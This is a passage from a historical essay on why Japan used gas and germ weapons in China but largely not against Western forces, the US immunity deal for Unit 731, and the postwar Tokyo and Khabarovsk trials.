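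Tojo's other two reasons are more convincing, because both were true and neither makes him look better. American factories far outproduced Japan's, and American bombers based in China had begun to reach southern Japan that June. The choice was still difficult, because if gas had saved the Marianas, it would also have kept the main American bomber force out of range for longer. He must have thought that gas could not save the islands, or that the Americans would find another way to retaliate.

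### The recall and the defence of the home islands

In the summer of 1944 the Japanese army recalled its gas munitions from troops in the field to depots in the rear. According to the Office of the Chief Chemical Officer, the army feared that a desperate Germany would use gas and that the Allies would then retaliate against Japan as well. Roosevelt had threatened to retaliate only against the Axis country that used gas, but the fear was reasonable, because a gas war in Europe would have removed the main American reason for not using gas in Asia.

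The army also worried that a cut-off Japanese unit might use gas in desperation and bring full-scale retaliation on Japan. To avoid a general gas war, the high command was prepared to overlook small local uses of gas by the Allies, although it would have tried to respond to large ones.

Papers that American troops captured on Leyte, in the Philippines, confirm this part of the officers' account. A chemical plan that the US Sixth Army issued on 3 December 1944, reproduced on the group blog Chicago Boyz, summarises Japanese orders of July 1944 to all troops in the Leyte area. The orders told them not to use smoke or gas munitions without a special order, and to give the Allies no excuse to retaliate. This is the best single piece of evidence that fear of retaliation shaped Japanese policy, because the officers who wrote the orders were trying to control their own soldiers and had no war crimes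 court in mind.

The recall was incomplete. American forces found dumps on Leyte containing shells and other munitions filled with tear gas, vomiting gas and hydrogen cyanide. Prisoners said every unit from the company upwards had received gas munitions, including 75-millimetre shells filled with blister agents, though they may have been remembering supplies from before July. Even so, many commanders in the Philippines could probably have used gas if they had chosen to disobey.

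Japan stopped making poison gas in mid-1944 and converted the plants to other work. When an invasion of the home islands seemed close, the army considered using gas on the landing beaches but rejected the idea. It had too little gas for a large operation and too few aircraft to deliver it, and it wanted the aircraft it had to carry high explosive in suicide attacks on the invasion fleet. By then American incendiary raids had shown how easily bombers could reach Japanese cities. The investigators found the remaining gas munitions in ordinary supply depots, with no sign of a special plan for them.

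Civilians had very little protection against gas. The government had distributed about 9.7 million gas masks since 1941, in a country of more than seventy million people. Tokyo had 3.7 million masks and Hiroshima 186,000, and the investigators thought the masks inferior. The government had built only four public gas shelters and ran no anti-gas courses for the public. The neighbourhood commanders who were supposed to lead everyone else received two or three hours of instruction.

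In February 1945, the British report *The Japanese Attitude Towards Gas* (Brunskill and Davidson-Pratt, 1945) described interviews with intelligence agencies. The general opinion was that the Japanese were extremely unlikely to start using gas and were worried that the Allies would.

Japan had reason to fear American gas. In a June 1945 poll, 40 per cent of Americans favoured using gas if it would reduce American casualties. In a poll the previous September, which asked a different question, 23 per cent had favoured gassing Japanese cities. The US Chemical Warfare Service estimated that gas bombing could cause five to ten million Japanese casualties, but the service was promoting its own weapon, so the figure deserves caution. SIPRI also shows that the Americans were unready for a gas war. Their plans required 1,139,000 gas bombs for the first month, and in mid-July 1945 they had 248,000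 in the Pacific. Japan was right about American industrial capacity but overestimated the stocks that American commanders had at hand. Bix's statement that Japan feared American stockpiles close to the front may describe what Tokyo believed, but it exaggerates the size of those stockpiles.

### Gas against Western troops

A few Japanese soldiers did use gas on Americans. SIPRI concludes that they lit irritant smoke candles, and apparently threw grenades filled with hydrogen cyanide, on a number of occasions in the Pacific islands. The attacks were always small, and either junior officers ordered them without approval from above or individual soldiers used whatever they had. The only case SIPRI dates and places is the use of cyanide grenades on Guadalcanal in January 1943, when the Japanese were losing the island. SIPRI's source is F. J. Brown's study of American gas policy, which makes the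 case fairly well attested, though this does not establish how many men the grenades hurt.

The best-documented incident took place in Manila. On 15 March 1945 the Sixth Army's chemical officer reported that Japanese troops had used candles and artillery shells to release tear gas and vomiting gas against parts of the 1st Cavalry Division during the fighting for the city. He blamed suicide squads and judged that they had acted against Japanese army policy, since nobody had attempted a large co-ordinated attack with the gas available. His report is contemporary and official, and he had no reason to play down Japanese crimes to his own army. But it gives no dates, places or casualty figures, and he inferred the policy from the small scale of the attacks.

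The evidence for British forces is much weaker. SIPRI mentions an unconfirmed report that the Japanese bombed Singapore with mustard gas in December 1941. Such an attack would have seriously breached the army's order in the first weeks of the war, in a large city that journalists were covering. Britain would have had every reason to publicise it, so the story probably has no basis. Japan also accused the Allies of using gas and germs in Burma, which SIPRI suspects was a reply to Chinese accusations.

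The United States did not retaliate for the gas in Manila. Both sides were therefore willing to ignore small, local uses of gas, as long as neither high command had ordered them. This tolerance made the restraint more stable, because a frightened lieutenant could not start a gas war by himself. It also left American troops less protected against minor gas attacks than Roosevelt's public statements implied.

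### Germ plans against the United States

From November 1944 Japan released thousands of balloons to carry bombs across the Pacific to North America. American officials feared that some might carry disease. A US National Archives guide to wartime records on germ warfare lists intelligence that named "bacillus bombs or free balloons" as possible means of delivery. After the war, investigators found no evidence linking the balloons to germ warfare, but they did not rule it out. The case for germ balloons rests on suspicion and Japan's known ability to breed germs. Japan launched so many balloons that a germ attack of any size would probably have left some trace in the wreckage or among the people who found it.

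Decades later, former members of Unit 731 told journalists of a plan to attack San Diego with plague in September 1945. A submarine would carry an aircraft across the Pacific, and the aircraft would drop infected fleas on the city. The Japanese navy did have submarines that could carry aircraft, and the unit had dropped fleas from the air at Ningbo. But this evidence consists of memories of an operation that never took place, and the unit could have discussed a plan without the high command approving it. The evidence supports the view that some officers wanted to attack the United States with germs, but it does not show that Tokyo would have let them.

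Japan had good military reasons not to use germ weapons. The General Staff lost trust in them after the Zhejiang campaign of 1942. SIPRI argues that every restraint on gas applied far more strongly to germs, and that by 1945 no country had a biological weapon clearly better than its conventional or chemical ones.

Germs were easier to deny than gas, so fear of punishment alone should have deterred Japan less from using them. Distance partly explains why Japan still did not use them against America. The army could reach a Chinese city with an ordinary aircraft from a nearby airfield. To reach California, it would have had to risk a submarine and its crew to deliver a few kilograms of fleas, and Americans would have known whom to blame after such a raid.

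### Which explanation fits

Historians and participants have offered several reasons why Japan used gas and germs in China but not against American and British forces. The table shows what we would expect if each were the only reason, including on the Soviet front, where Japan kept gas ready throughout the war.

| Explanation | China | Western forces | Soviet front |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of retaliation | Frequent use | Restraint, firmer as bombers came closer | Restraint |
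| Law and morality | Restraint | Restraint | Restraint |
| Poor readiness | Use, since stocks were there | Little use | Use possible, since stocks were there |
| Lack of military need | Use in difficult battles | Use after 1942, when Japan was losing | Use in the defeat of 1939 |
| Racial or colonial contempt | Frequent use | Restraint, except towards Asian troops | Restraint |
| **What happened** | About 2,000 attacks, by the best count | A few small, unauthorised uses | No known gas attack; one small germ attack |

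Law and morality are the weakest explanations for Japan's restraint. If Japan had respected the ban in general, it would not have used gas or germs in China either, and a strict reading of the treaties would have protected China first. SIPRI concludes that the law mattered mainly by slowing the acceptance of gas as an ordinary weapon. It also concludes that the law would have had almost no effect where gas offered a clear advantage and no risk, and both conditions held in China.

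Japan's lack of readiness explains more. SIPRI calls the lack of gas in the right places, together with shipping problems, the "overwhelming constraint" when the General Staff reconsidered using gas. American attacks on Japanese shipping were making supply very difficult by 1944. But the army itself had decided where to keep its gas, whom to train and when to stop production. The decisions it made in 1944 followed from the fear of a gas war, so they are not a separate cause. The General Staff would also hardly have asked to use gas in the Marianas if it had thought that none could get there.

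Lack of need explains Japan's restraint well in the first months of the Pacific war, when it was winning, but poorly afterwards. By 1944 its garrisons were dying almost to the last man on one island after another, the kind of emergency in which the Yichang garrison had used gas. American planners assumed that Japan would be readier to use gas in defence of Kyushu, the southernmost main island, than it had been before.

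Gas was probably also less attractive in the Pacific because American soldiers, unlike most Chinese ones, had masks and training. SIPRI thinks that senior Japanese officers came away from China believing that gas might work against a poorly protected enemy but not against a sophisticated army. This cannot fully explain Japan's restraint, because mustard gas burns skin that a mask does not cover, and because the Leyte orders gave retaliation as the reason for not using gas.

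SIPRI also draws on Brown's conclusion that armies everywhere had never really accepted gas, and that this did more to prevent its use than fear of retaliation. In this view, armies strongly feared retaliation but had little desire to use gas anyway. This explanation is persuasive for Britain and Germany, but much less so for Japan, whose commanders lost their early dislike of gas within a year of starting to use it.

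Contempt is harder to separate from fear, because the people whom Japan despised were mostly people who could not retaliate. The same was true of Nazi Germany, which kept gas off the battlefield but murdered concentration camp prisoners with it. Some cases help to separate the two. The British army in Burma consisted largely of Indian and African soldiers, and SIPRI records no gas attack on them. The Chinese alleged that Japan used gas during its advance through Toungoo, a Burmese town that Chinese troops defended in 1942. If so, Japan used gas on Chinese soldiers and spared Britain's Asian soldiers in the same campaign. One side's unproven allegation is weak evidence, but it suggests that Japan's choice depended on the power behind the soldiers and not on their race. The historian Yuki Tanaka's allegation that Japan tested poison on American prisoners also suggests this.

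Contempt probably also made it easier for Japanese officers to treat Chinese soldiers and villagers as test subjects, and it may have made Allied governments slower to act on what they knew.

Fear of retaliation fits all three fronts better than any other explanation. The Soviet Union had gas in the Far East, according to Wakabayashi, and after the war its navy dumped some 30,000 tons of chemical weapons in the Sea of Japan. Japanese officers thought poorly of the Soviet army's gas training in 1938, yet Japanese forces are not known to have used gas in their defeat at Nomonhan a year later. Some of Ishii's men did contaminate a river there. Nor did Japanese forces use gas when the Soviet army overran Manchuria in August 1945, but that campaign was too short to be a strong test.

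Even this explanation has difficulties. In December 1941 the Americans had no way to bomb Japan with gas, so the first order must have come partly from the army's confidence and from caution about the future. After the war a senior officer explained the army's odd placing of its anti-gas stores by saying, "we knew that the Americans would not use gas warfare". SIPRI suggests that such men concluded this from the American failure to punish gas attacks in China. The remark seems to contradict Tojo, but the officer may have meant only that the Americans would not use gas first, as Roosevelt had promised. Kwantung Army intelligence officers also once reported that the Chinese had fired phosgene shells, in September 1938. SIPRI thinks that the shells, if they existed, may have come from captured Japanese stocks, and a single such barrage would not have made China an enemy to fear.

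### When a breach pays

The deterrence explanation reduces to a simple rule. Let g be what a party gains from breaking a restraint, q the chance that somebody punishes the breach, and L the loss it suffers if they do. The party breaks the restraint when

g > q × L.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a gas attack is worth 1 unit to the attacker and that full retaliation would do it 100 units of harm. The attacker then breaks the ban only if it thinks the chance of retaliation is below 1 in 100. When the possible loss is so much larger than the gain, a small risk is enough to deter. To be deterred from using gas in the Marianas, Tojo only had to think there was more than a remote chance that the Americans would retaliate with gas.

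The rule also accounts for changes over time. In early 1942 American retaliation could do Japan little harm, but gas offered Japan almost no gain either. By 1944 the possible gain had grown, but the possible loss had grown much more. For soldiers about to die in Manila, L was close to zero, because nothing the Americans did to Japanese cities could make their own position worse. Only discipline or a lack of gas could stop them from using it, so the army recalled its munitions as well as issuing orders.

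Other explanations fit the same rule. Masks and poor supplies reduce g. Conscience and law restrain an attacker even if nobody would punish it, so a scrupulous government needs a larger gain before it breaks the ban. Contempt for the victim weakens that restraint, and in China it seems to have left very little.

A pledge to protect a weaker ally has to raise q, because the ally cannot raise it alone. The protector must detect the attack and then be willing to respond, so q is the chance of detection multiplied by the chance of a response. If the protector can prove one attack in four and would respond to one proven attack in fifty, q is 25 per cent of 2 per cent, or 0.5 per cent, which is still too low. The table compares this vague pledge with some alternatives. All the numbers are invented.

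| Target | g | q | L | q × L | Attacker's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong state with its own gas | 1 | 50% | 100 | 50 | Holds back |
| Weak state, no protector | 1 | 0.1% | 100 | 0.1 | Attacks |
| Weak state, vague pledge | 1 | 0.5% | 100 | 0.5 | Attacks |
| Same pledge, every attack proven | 1 | 2% | 100 | 2 | Holds back |
| Every attack proven, but a mild response | 1 | 2% | 10 | 0.2 | Attacks |
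| Vague pledge, but the ally has masks | 0.4 | 0.5% | 100 | 0.5 | Holds back |

In this example, better detection makes the pledge work even though the protector is no more willing to fight. Nobody had arranged such detection in China in 1942. The response also has to be severe. If Tokyo expected a few gas bombs on its troops in China in return for a gas attack there, its possible loss was far below 100, and punishment would have had to be many times more likely to deter the attack. Tokyo probably saw the choice this way before American bombers could reach Japan.

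A pledge also deters less each time the protector ignores a breach. Laplace's rule of succession, a textbook formula for someone who starts with no idea of the odds, puts the chance that the next attack will be punished at 1 ÷ (n + 2) after n unpunished attacks. After 98 such attacks the chance is 1 per cent, the threshold in the example. At the rough rate of nine attacks a month that the Chinese totals imply for the second half of the war, Japan would have reached that threshold in eleven months. Real officers do not estimate odds this way, but they do notice when attacks go unpunished.

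Carrying out the threat could also have hurt the ally it was meant to protect. In 1945 American planners believed that if they started a gas war, Japan could still cause terrible harm to civilians in China, Manchuria and Korea. A protector who expects this has a reason not to carry out its threat, and an attacker can guess that. Giving the ally masks and training avoids the problem because it makes an attack less worthwhile without requiring anyone to retaliate. In the last row of the table, masks and training turn a pledge that fails into one that works.

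## Immunity for Unit 731 and the Tokyo Trial, 1945–1948

Roosevelt had threatened to answer Japanese gas attacks with American gas. After the surrender, the Allies could punish Japan in court without risking retaliation. But American forces ran the occupation and controlled access to most of the suspects, so any punishment for gas or germ warfare depended on what American officials wanted from those men.

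### Burned records and missing witnesses

The Soviet army invaded Manchuria on 9 August 1945. Within days Ishii's staff had killed the remaining prisoners, blown up much of the Pingfan compound and left by train for Korea and Japan. *A Scientific Method to the Madness of Unit 731's Human Experimentation* (Johnson, 2021) reports that the army burned almost all its records of the experiments and that historians know of no prisoner who survived. By contrast, many prisoners survived the German camps, and some testified against the doctors.

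Hundreds of autopsy reports and a few photographs escaped the fires and still exist, according to *Cultural context in medical ethics*, an article on the lessons of Japanese medical history. Most of the senior staff reached Japan, where only the United States had jurisdiction over them.

Burning the records left prosecutors short of documents. It also meant that anyone who wanted the research results had to get them from Ishii and his colleagues, who could therefore bargain with what they knew.

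### Sanders and Thompson, 1945–1946

Lieutenant Colonel Murray Sanders arrived in September 1945 from Camp Detrick, the American army's germ-warfare laboratory in Maryland. He relied at first on his interpreter, Naito Ryoichi, a Japanese army doctor who should himself have been investigated. Harris, in *Japanese Biomedical Experimentation During the World-War-II Era*, describes Naito as one of Ishii's most trusted colleagues and the former commander of the Singapore unit.

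In November Sanders reported that Japan had run a major germ-warfare programme with Ishii at its centre. His informants had denied experimenting on people. Almost forty years later Sanders said that MacArthur, the American general in charge of the occupation, had let him promise the scientists that they would not be prosecuted. His account is the only evidence of this promise. If he remembered correctly, the first promise of immunity came long before anyone in Washington considered granting it.

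Lieutenant Colonel Arvo Thompson, also from Camp Detrick, questioned Ishii himself early in 1946, after American agents found him. Ishii admitted to some research on germ weapons but denied human experiments and attacks on China. Thompson noticed that supposedly independent informants gave very similar answers and suspected that somebody had coached them. He was right to be suspicious, but he had no documents or prisoners to check their answers against.

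### The Soviet request

Soviet forces had captured two of the unit's officers, Kawashima and Karasawa, who could contradict Ishii. Both made statements in Soviet custody, and in the autumn of 1946 Soviet prosecutors at the Tokyo Trial offered this evidence to their American colleagues.

The Americans turned it down on 13 December. Frank Tavenner, a senior American prosecutor, explained why in *Bacteriological Warfare* (1946), a memorandum to the Soviet prosecutor A. N. Vasilyev. He wrote that the judges would hear evidence of atrocities only if the prosecution could assure them that some of the accused were associated with the acts. An experienced American investigator had spent seven weeks investigating Ishii's unit and found no evidence that the General Staff in Tokyo had ordered the experiments or received reports on them. Tavenner thought it unreasonable to ask the Soviet Union to produce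 its witnesses.

The investigator was probably Thompson, so Tavenner's claim of "no evidence" rested largely on questioning the suspects. Harris notes that the germ programme cost about $90 million a year in 1998 dollars, and asks how the high command could have approved that much without knowing what it was for. Tavenner could not have seen the diary of Imoto, a staff officer, which records the General Staff's part in the germ attacks, but Kawashima could have told him about Ishii's dealings with Tokyo.

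Tavenner also had a suitable defendant in General Umezu Yoshijiro, who was on trial in Tokyo. Umezu had commanded the Kwantung Army, to which Unit 731 belonged, from September 1939 to July 1944. The judges sentenced him to life in prison for waging aggressive war but acquitted him on the atrocity counts. Evidence about the unit might have led to a conviction on those counts, although the prosecution would still have had to show what Umezu knew.

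In January 1947 the Soviets asked to question Ishii and two of his colleagues. In February Cresap circulated a report approving the request (*Message from J. B. Cresap, Commander of U.S. Navy*, 1947). American intelligence interviewed the men first. The archive copy of the *Affidavit of Interrogation of Ishii, Shiro on 16 June 1947* (1947) lists Colonel Smirnov as the questioner and an American officer, Lieutenant Colonel McQuail, as "sponsor". Smirnov later prosecuted at the Khabarovsk trial.

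The request backfired on the Soviet prosecutors. Washington learned from it that Unit 731 had experimented on people, which two American investigators had failed to establish. It also gave American interrogators a useful threat, because the scientists were far more afraid of the Soviet Union than of the United States.

### What Ishii asked for

The third investigator, Norbert Fell, arrived from Camp Detrick in April 1947. He knew about the Soviet evidence, and his informants stopped denying the experiments. Ishii offered to tell everything if the Americans gave him, his superiors and his subordinates written immunity.

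On 6 May MacArthur's headquarters asked Washington what it could offer. It reported that the Japanese had already disclosed a good deal through persuasion and fear of the Soviet Union. It expected to learn more by telling them that their information would stay "in intelligence channels" and would not serve as evidence of war crimes. It thought that getting the complete story, including Ishii's plans and theories, would probably require giving him the written immunity he wanted.

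Written immunity would have been a legal commitment that Ishii could show to a court. A promise to keep information in intelligence channels did not forbid a trial based on other evidence, and he could not have enforced it. In practice the difference was small, because the Americans held nearly all the evidence a trial would have needed.

### The committee's paper of 1 August 1947

MacArthur's question went to the State-War-Navy Coordinating Committee, through which the three departments settled occupation policy. The Los Angeles Times' *Memos Say U.S. Hid Japanese War Crime* quotes the committee's paper of 1 August 1947, using copies Harris obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. The committee gave two main reasons for protecting the scientists.

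The first reason was that the Japanese data were "the only known source of data from scientifically controlled experiments" on the direct effect of germ weapons on people. American researchers had relied on animal tests, which the committee called inconclusive. The second reason was secrecy. The committee believed that the Soviet Union had only a small part of the information and that a war crimes trial would reveal the data to every country. Prosecuting Ishii would also stop him and his colleagues from providing more.

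The committee recognized that keeping the information in intelligence channels was "equivalent to an agreement that this government will not prosecute" anyone involved in germ warfare that included war crimes. China Daily's *Devil's deal stole justice from dead* quotes the conclusion of the committee's report on the Soviet request, that the data's importance to national security would "far outweigh" the value of a prosecution. The newspaper belongs to the Chinese state, but other sources quote the same sentence. According to the article, Karasawa's affidavit was attached to the report as an appendix, so officials in Washington read a statement that the judges in Tokyo never saw.

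The committee overstated its argument about secrecy. A prosecutor does not need to read laboratory results aloud to prove that a doctor killed prisoners, and a court can hear sensitive evidence in private. The Soviet Union already held Kawashima, Karasawa and other members of the unit, so it did not need a trial in Tokyo to learn that the experiments had taken place, though it might have learned technical details from one.

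The decision is even harder to defend when compared with American policy in Germany. *United States Responses to Japanese Wartime Inhuman Experimentation after World War II* (Brody, Leonard and colleagues, 2014) notes that American officials discovered similar inhuman experiments by both defeated countries in 1945–46. According to the study, the United States helped to put the German doctors on trial and publicised their crimes, but played an equally important part in concealing those of the Japanese. On 20 August 1947, less than three weeks after the committee's paper, an American court in Nuremberg sentenced seven defendants in the doctors' trial to death.

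The Los Angeles Times quotes committee minutes of 26 September in which an unnamed official conceded that the government "may at a later date be seriously embarrassed" if the negotiations became public. In the quoted passage, he worried about publicity and did not mention the prisoners.

### What was granted, and what was only understood

Fell finished his summary in June, after nineteen Japanese scientists had prepared an English report on the human experiments. In July MacArthur's intelligence chief was already congratulating himself on the results. The scientists had talked before Washington settled what to promise them, so by September it was rather late to argue over the terms.

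No signed grant of immunity to Ishii has come to light. Officials first tolerated an understanding and later approved it, and none of them had to sign a pardon. This has let the American army describe the episode in different ways. The army had denied the story since 1981, but it confirmed the basic facts to the Los Angeles Times in the late 1980s. Norman Covert, an army spokesman and historian at Fort Detrick (formerly Camp Detrick), said there had been a joint decision not to prosecute, to keep the information out of Soviet hands. He also said that he and the government would never say "that a deal was made", though people could interpret it that way.

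Edward Drea, an army historian in Washington, told the newspaper that prosecutors did not have enough evidence. A telegram of 22 June 1947, *WAR 80671* (1947), supports his claim. In it, the War Department asked MacArthur's legal section for everything it had on whether Ishii's group had broken the laws of war, and noted that the section's existing evidence did not justify a trial.

Drea's explanation may be true of the legal section's files, but it does not explain why those files were so thin. In the same weeks, Fell was collecting detailed accounts from the suspects and sending them to intelligence officers. The committee then recommended keeping those accounts from prosecutors. The US government cannot reasonably cite a lack of evidence as its reason for not prosecuting when it withheld its best evidence.

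It is less certain how far up the decision went. *The United States and the Japanese Mengele* (Reed, 2006) reports that prosecution documents reached President Truman in 1947, stamped for the "Commander-in-Chief U.S. forces" to read. The stamp alone does not show that Truman read them, because the commander-in-chief in Tokyo was MacArthur. Nobody has found a comment by Truman on the subject.

The immunity deal might have been impossible if officials had believed that the victims included Americans. Japanese Communists and others alleged after the war that the unit had tested germ bombs and vaccines on prisoners of war, and possibly on Americans. According to the Los Angeles Times, American authorities dismissed such charges in August 1947 as hearsay and rumour. The National Archives guide lists reports from the prisoner-of-war camp at Mukden, in Manchuria, that found no evidence of germ experiments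 there, which is some evidence against the allegation for that camp. But dismissing the allegation as rumour also removed the strongest political objection to the deal.

### The payments

In 2005 Tsuneishi found two top-secret memoranda of July 1947 by Brigadier General Charles Willoughby, MacArthur's intelligence chief, and Reed published an account of them the next year. Willoughby wrote that his office had given the scientists direct payments, food, gifts and entertainment, and had paid their hotel bills and their board while they searched for buried evidence. The total came to no more than 150,000 to 200,000 yen.

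Reed converts this to about $2,000 at 2006 exchange rates, which are a poor guide to its value in 1947. At the occupation's military rate of 50 yen to the dollar, it was worth $3,000 to $4,000. The Japanese government's wage standard in July 1947 assumed average pay of 1,800 yen a month, so the total equalled seven to nine years of an ordinary worker's wages. A number of people shared it. Hill, the next investigator, later put the total outlay at 250,000 yen.

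These sums were welcome when food was scarce, but they were too small to be the main inducement. The scientists were protecting their lives, and many had careers to resume. *Global research on Unit 731 medical atrocities* (Yang and Wang, 2026) describes former members becoming university presidents, professors, company heads and leaders of medical associations. Naito founded the Green Cross pharmaceutical company. Ishii died at home in 1959.

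Willoughby was asking for money when he called the expense "a mere pittance" for the fruit of twenty years of research, so he had reason to praise what it had bought. His budget for such payments had just been restricted, and he warned General Chamberlin in Washington that without more money it would become harder to get people to talk. He also hoped that the Japanese might now disclose work on chemical warfare and "death rays".

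### Were the data worth it?

The last of the investigators, Edwin Hill, head of basic sciences at Camp Detrick, went to Japan in the autumn of 1947 with the pathologist Joseph Victor. They interviewed scientists and collected pathological material, and Hill reported in December that the evidence had "greatly supplemented and amplified" existing knowledge. He also wrote that American laboratories could not have obtained such information because of "scruples" about human experiments. According to BioEdge, a bioethics news site, Brody and colleagues suspect that the Americans appreciated what the Japanese had achieved without such scruples. They call this conjecture, but Hill's wording makes it reasonable.

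Harris, who did more than anyone else writing in English to expose the deal, judged the data to be of minor significance at best. According to Johnson, Harris agreed with Sanders that the experiments were "crude" and "ineffective". But Sanders may have based his opinion on what he learned in 1945, when his informants concealed the programme's human experiments from him.

Harris had other grounds for his view. His chapter describes more than six years of failed attempts to build a bomb that could deliver live germs, with over 6,000 bombs used in the tests. The attacks on Chinese cities also had unimpressive military results. The historian Till Bärnighausen, whom Johnson also discusses, found that many of the experiments lacked scientific rigour, but he made exceptions for some, including the frostbite studies. *Cultural context in medical ethics* adds that American officials bungled the debriefing.

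Johnson, who considers the laboratory work rigorous, disagrees. He argues that the unit applied its results in three attacks in China, and that the data therefore met American expectations. He still thinks the immunity deal was unjustified.

This disagreement is partly about what the data were useful for. American researchers may have learned something from the unit's laboratory results about how people fall ill that animal tests could not show them. The results did not give them a working weapon, because Ishii never had one. The committee was probably right that no other country had such data, but Harris's evidence shows that it was wrong to treat rarity as proof of value.

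There was also no good way to check the information, since most of the records had been burned. Willoughby boasted of a skilful psychological approach to the pathologists, who had sworn not to incriminate one another. With their freedom also at stake, these men had reason to leave out some things and exaggerate others. The best corroboration was the physical material the Americans received, which, according to the Los Angeles Times, included photographs of 8,000 slides of tissue and blood from people and animals.

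An army spokesman told the newspaper that these materials went back to Japan in the early 1950s. Harris's critics and supporters could both cite the return, since the army may have found the materials useless or may already have copied them. Reed says that thousands of tissue slides were still on file at Fort Detrick. The two accounts conflict unless the army returned only part of the collection.

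Even much better data would not settle whether the deal was right. Hill's argument depended on other people having done what American rules forbade, and the deal gave anyone who later ran a program like Ishii's reason to think that good records might protect him from prosecution.

### One sentence about serums

Germ warfare came up at the Tokyo Trial only once, and almost by accident. In late August 1946 David Sutton, an American prosecutor, was reading a Chinese report on atrocities in Nanjing. It stated that the Tama detachment, the army's Nanjing germ unit, had taken civilian captives to a laboratory to test their reactions to poisonous serums. Sir William Webb, the Australian presiding judge, asked whether Sutton would offer more evidence of these tests. Sutton said he did not expect to at that time, and the prosecution never returned to the matter.

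B. V. A. Röling, the Dutch judge, was the last surviving member of the tribunal when the story became public in 1981. Reed quotes his protest that the American government had kept secret from the court "centrally ordered Japanese war criminality of the most disgusting kind". Röling said that nobody had offered evidence on germ warfare. He was nearly right, though he had evidently forgotten Sutton's sentence about it. The Chinese report was too vague to prove much, and no judge could have inferred the existence of Pingfan from it.

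Sutton's answer came eight months before Fell reached Japan, so the 1947 deal cannot explain it. In August 1946 the American prosecutors had denials from Ishii and Chinese reports on plague, some of which recorded doubts about its origin. Their caution was understandable then, but much less so in the autumn, when the Soviet statements arrived and Tavenner declined to call the witnesses. The trial lasted until November 1948, so the prosecution had ample time to add evidence had it wanted to.

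### Morrow's two days

The prosecutors had a much stronger case on gas. The indictment of April 1946 accused Japan of using poison gas, but only against China. It relied on the 1899 declaration and the Hague ban on poison, which both bound Japan, and so avoided the problem that Japan had not ratified the Geneva Protocol. China's Nationalist government produced its count of gas attacks the same year.

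Colonel Thomas Morrow, an American lawyer, prepared this part of the case. Wakabayashi reports that he submitted a detailed account of Japanese gas warfare in China from 1937 to 1945 that included the American intelligence file of November 1941. Morrow appeared before the tribunal for two days in August 1946. He suddenly returned to the United States without explanation, and the prosecution dropped the subject.

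Morrow's departure is weak evidence of a plot, because many American lawyers left the prosecution that year. It is harder to explain why nobody took over his work, since his report was already written and another prosecutor could have read it into the record.

Tavenner's later reason for leaving out germ warfare would not have applied to gas, because two of the accused, Hata and Tojo, had already told American investigators that Tokyo permitted some gases in China. A conviction was not certain, since the defence would have disputed that those gases were illegal, but the prosecution had a far stronger case on gas than the 1946 evidence gave it on germ warfare.

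### Why the prosecution dropped gas

Wakabayashi thinks it is fairly easy to see why the victors did not want to condemn Japan. The United States had used atomic bombs, had considered using chemical defoliants against Japan, and gave Unit 731's leaders immunity. The Soviet Union had its own mustard gas in the Far East. He suggests this made it awkward to "cast the first stone". His reasons are plausible together, but some are stronger than others.

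The atomic bomb was certainly embarrassing for the prosecution, but that alone is unlikely to explain why it avoided the issue of gas. On 14 May 1946 Ben Bruce Blakeney, an American defence lawyer, argued against the charge that Japan had murdered people at Pearl Harbor. He told the judges that if killing in war was murder, the court should consider who dropped the bomb on Hiroshima. The prosecution still did not drop the murder charges, the most prominent in the trial.

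The dates make it unlikely that Unit 731's immunity explains why poison gas disappeared from the trial. That happened in August 1946, and Washington did not consider Ishii's terms until May 1947. If Sanders did make a promise in 1945, the Americans may already have wanted to keep prosecutors away from chemical and biological weapons alike, but this explanation depends on one man's memory in old age.

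Soviet gas stocks are a poor explanation too. They were legal and would have embarrassed Moscow only if it had used them. A few months later, Soviet prosecutors were offering witnesses on germ warfare, which suggests they did not fear the subject of banned weapons.

America's own position on gas explains more. The United States had not ratified the Protocol, and Truman withdrew it from the Senate in April 1947. American planners had prepared to use gas against Japan in 1945. Officers who hoped to keep the weapon had good reason to avoid a judgment that using it was a crime.

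How much a conviction for gas warfare would have constrained the United States depended on its legal basis. The indictment had cited both the 1899 declaration and the Hague Regulations of 1907, which banned poison. The United States had never joined the declaration, so a conviction under it would not have affected American gas policy. The Regulations did bind the United States, and a ruling that their ban covered gas would have applied to the American army as much as to the Japanese one. No published order shows that anyone dropped the charge for this reason, but it is the only explanation that gave American officials a lasting interest in silence.

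China objected less strongly than it might have to the conduct of the trial because, by the summer of 1946, the Nationalist government was fighting a civil war against the Communists and needed American help, which left it in no position to quarrel with Washington. It had to rely on the same countries to prosecute the attacks that it had relied on to deter them.

The judges delivered their verdict in November 1948 and made no finding on gas. Hata received a life sentence for other crimes.

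## Later trials, lawsuits and abandoned weapons, 1949–2026

Thirteen months after the Tokyo tribunal's verdict, a Soviet military court tried twelve Japanese servicemen for germ warfare at Khabarovsk, in the Russian Far East. It was the only Allied trial devoted solely to that subject. Polunina (2014), in *Soviet War Crimes Policy in the Far East*, uses the published proceedings and Soviet government files to explain why the trial came so late and why the West ignored it.

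### The Khabarovsk trial

Soviet investigators searched for members of the germ units among some 600,000 Japanese prisoners and questioned more than 10,000 of them. Most of the Pingfan staff had escaped by train, so the prosecutors had to charge an odd mixture of twelve senior commanders, doctors, veterinarians and junior soldiers. Polunina thinks they cared more about showing how far the army as a whole was involved than about choosing the guiltiest men. The prosecutors charged the twelve with forming germ-warfare units, experimenting on people, using germ weapons in China and preparing to use them against the Soviet Union.

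| Sentence in a labour camp | Defendants |
|---|---|
| 25 years | Yamada Otozo, commander of the Kwantung Army; Kajitsuka Ryuji, its medical chief; Takahashi Takaatsu, its veterinary chief; Kawashima Kiyoshi, head of germ production at Unit 731 |
| 20 years | Karasawa Tomio, a section head under Kawashima; Sato Shunji, who had run the Guangzhou and Nanjing units |
| 18 years | Nishi Toshihide, chief of a Unit 731 branch |
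| 15 years | Mitomo Kazuo, a sergeant in Unit 100 |
| 12 years | Onoue Masao, chief of a Unit 731 branch |
| 10 years | Hirazakura Zensaku, a vet in Unit 100 |
| 3 years | Kurushima Yuji, a laboratory orderly |
| 2 years | Kikuchi Norimitsu, a corporal |

The hearings ran from 25 to 30 December 1949. The prosecutors relied on Japanese documents, witnesses and the defendants themselves. Eleven defendants confessed in full, while Kajitsuka admitted only part of the charges. Yamada said he had sanctioned the killing of Chinese, Russian and Manchurian prisoners whom the military police sent for experiments. The defence lawyers, experienced men from Moscow, did not contest the facts and asked only for milder punishment. Kawashima's counsel also thanked Stalin for saving the country from the Japanese.

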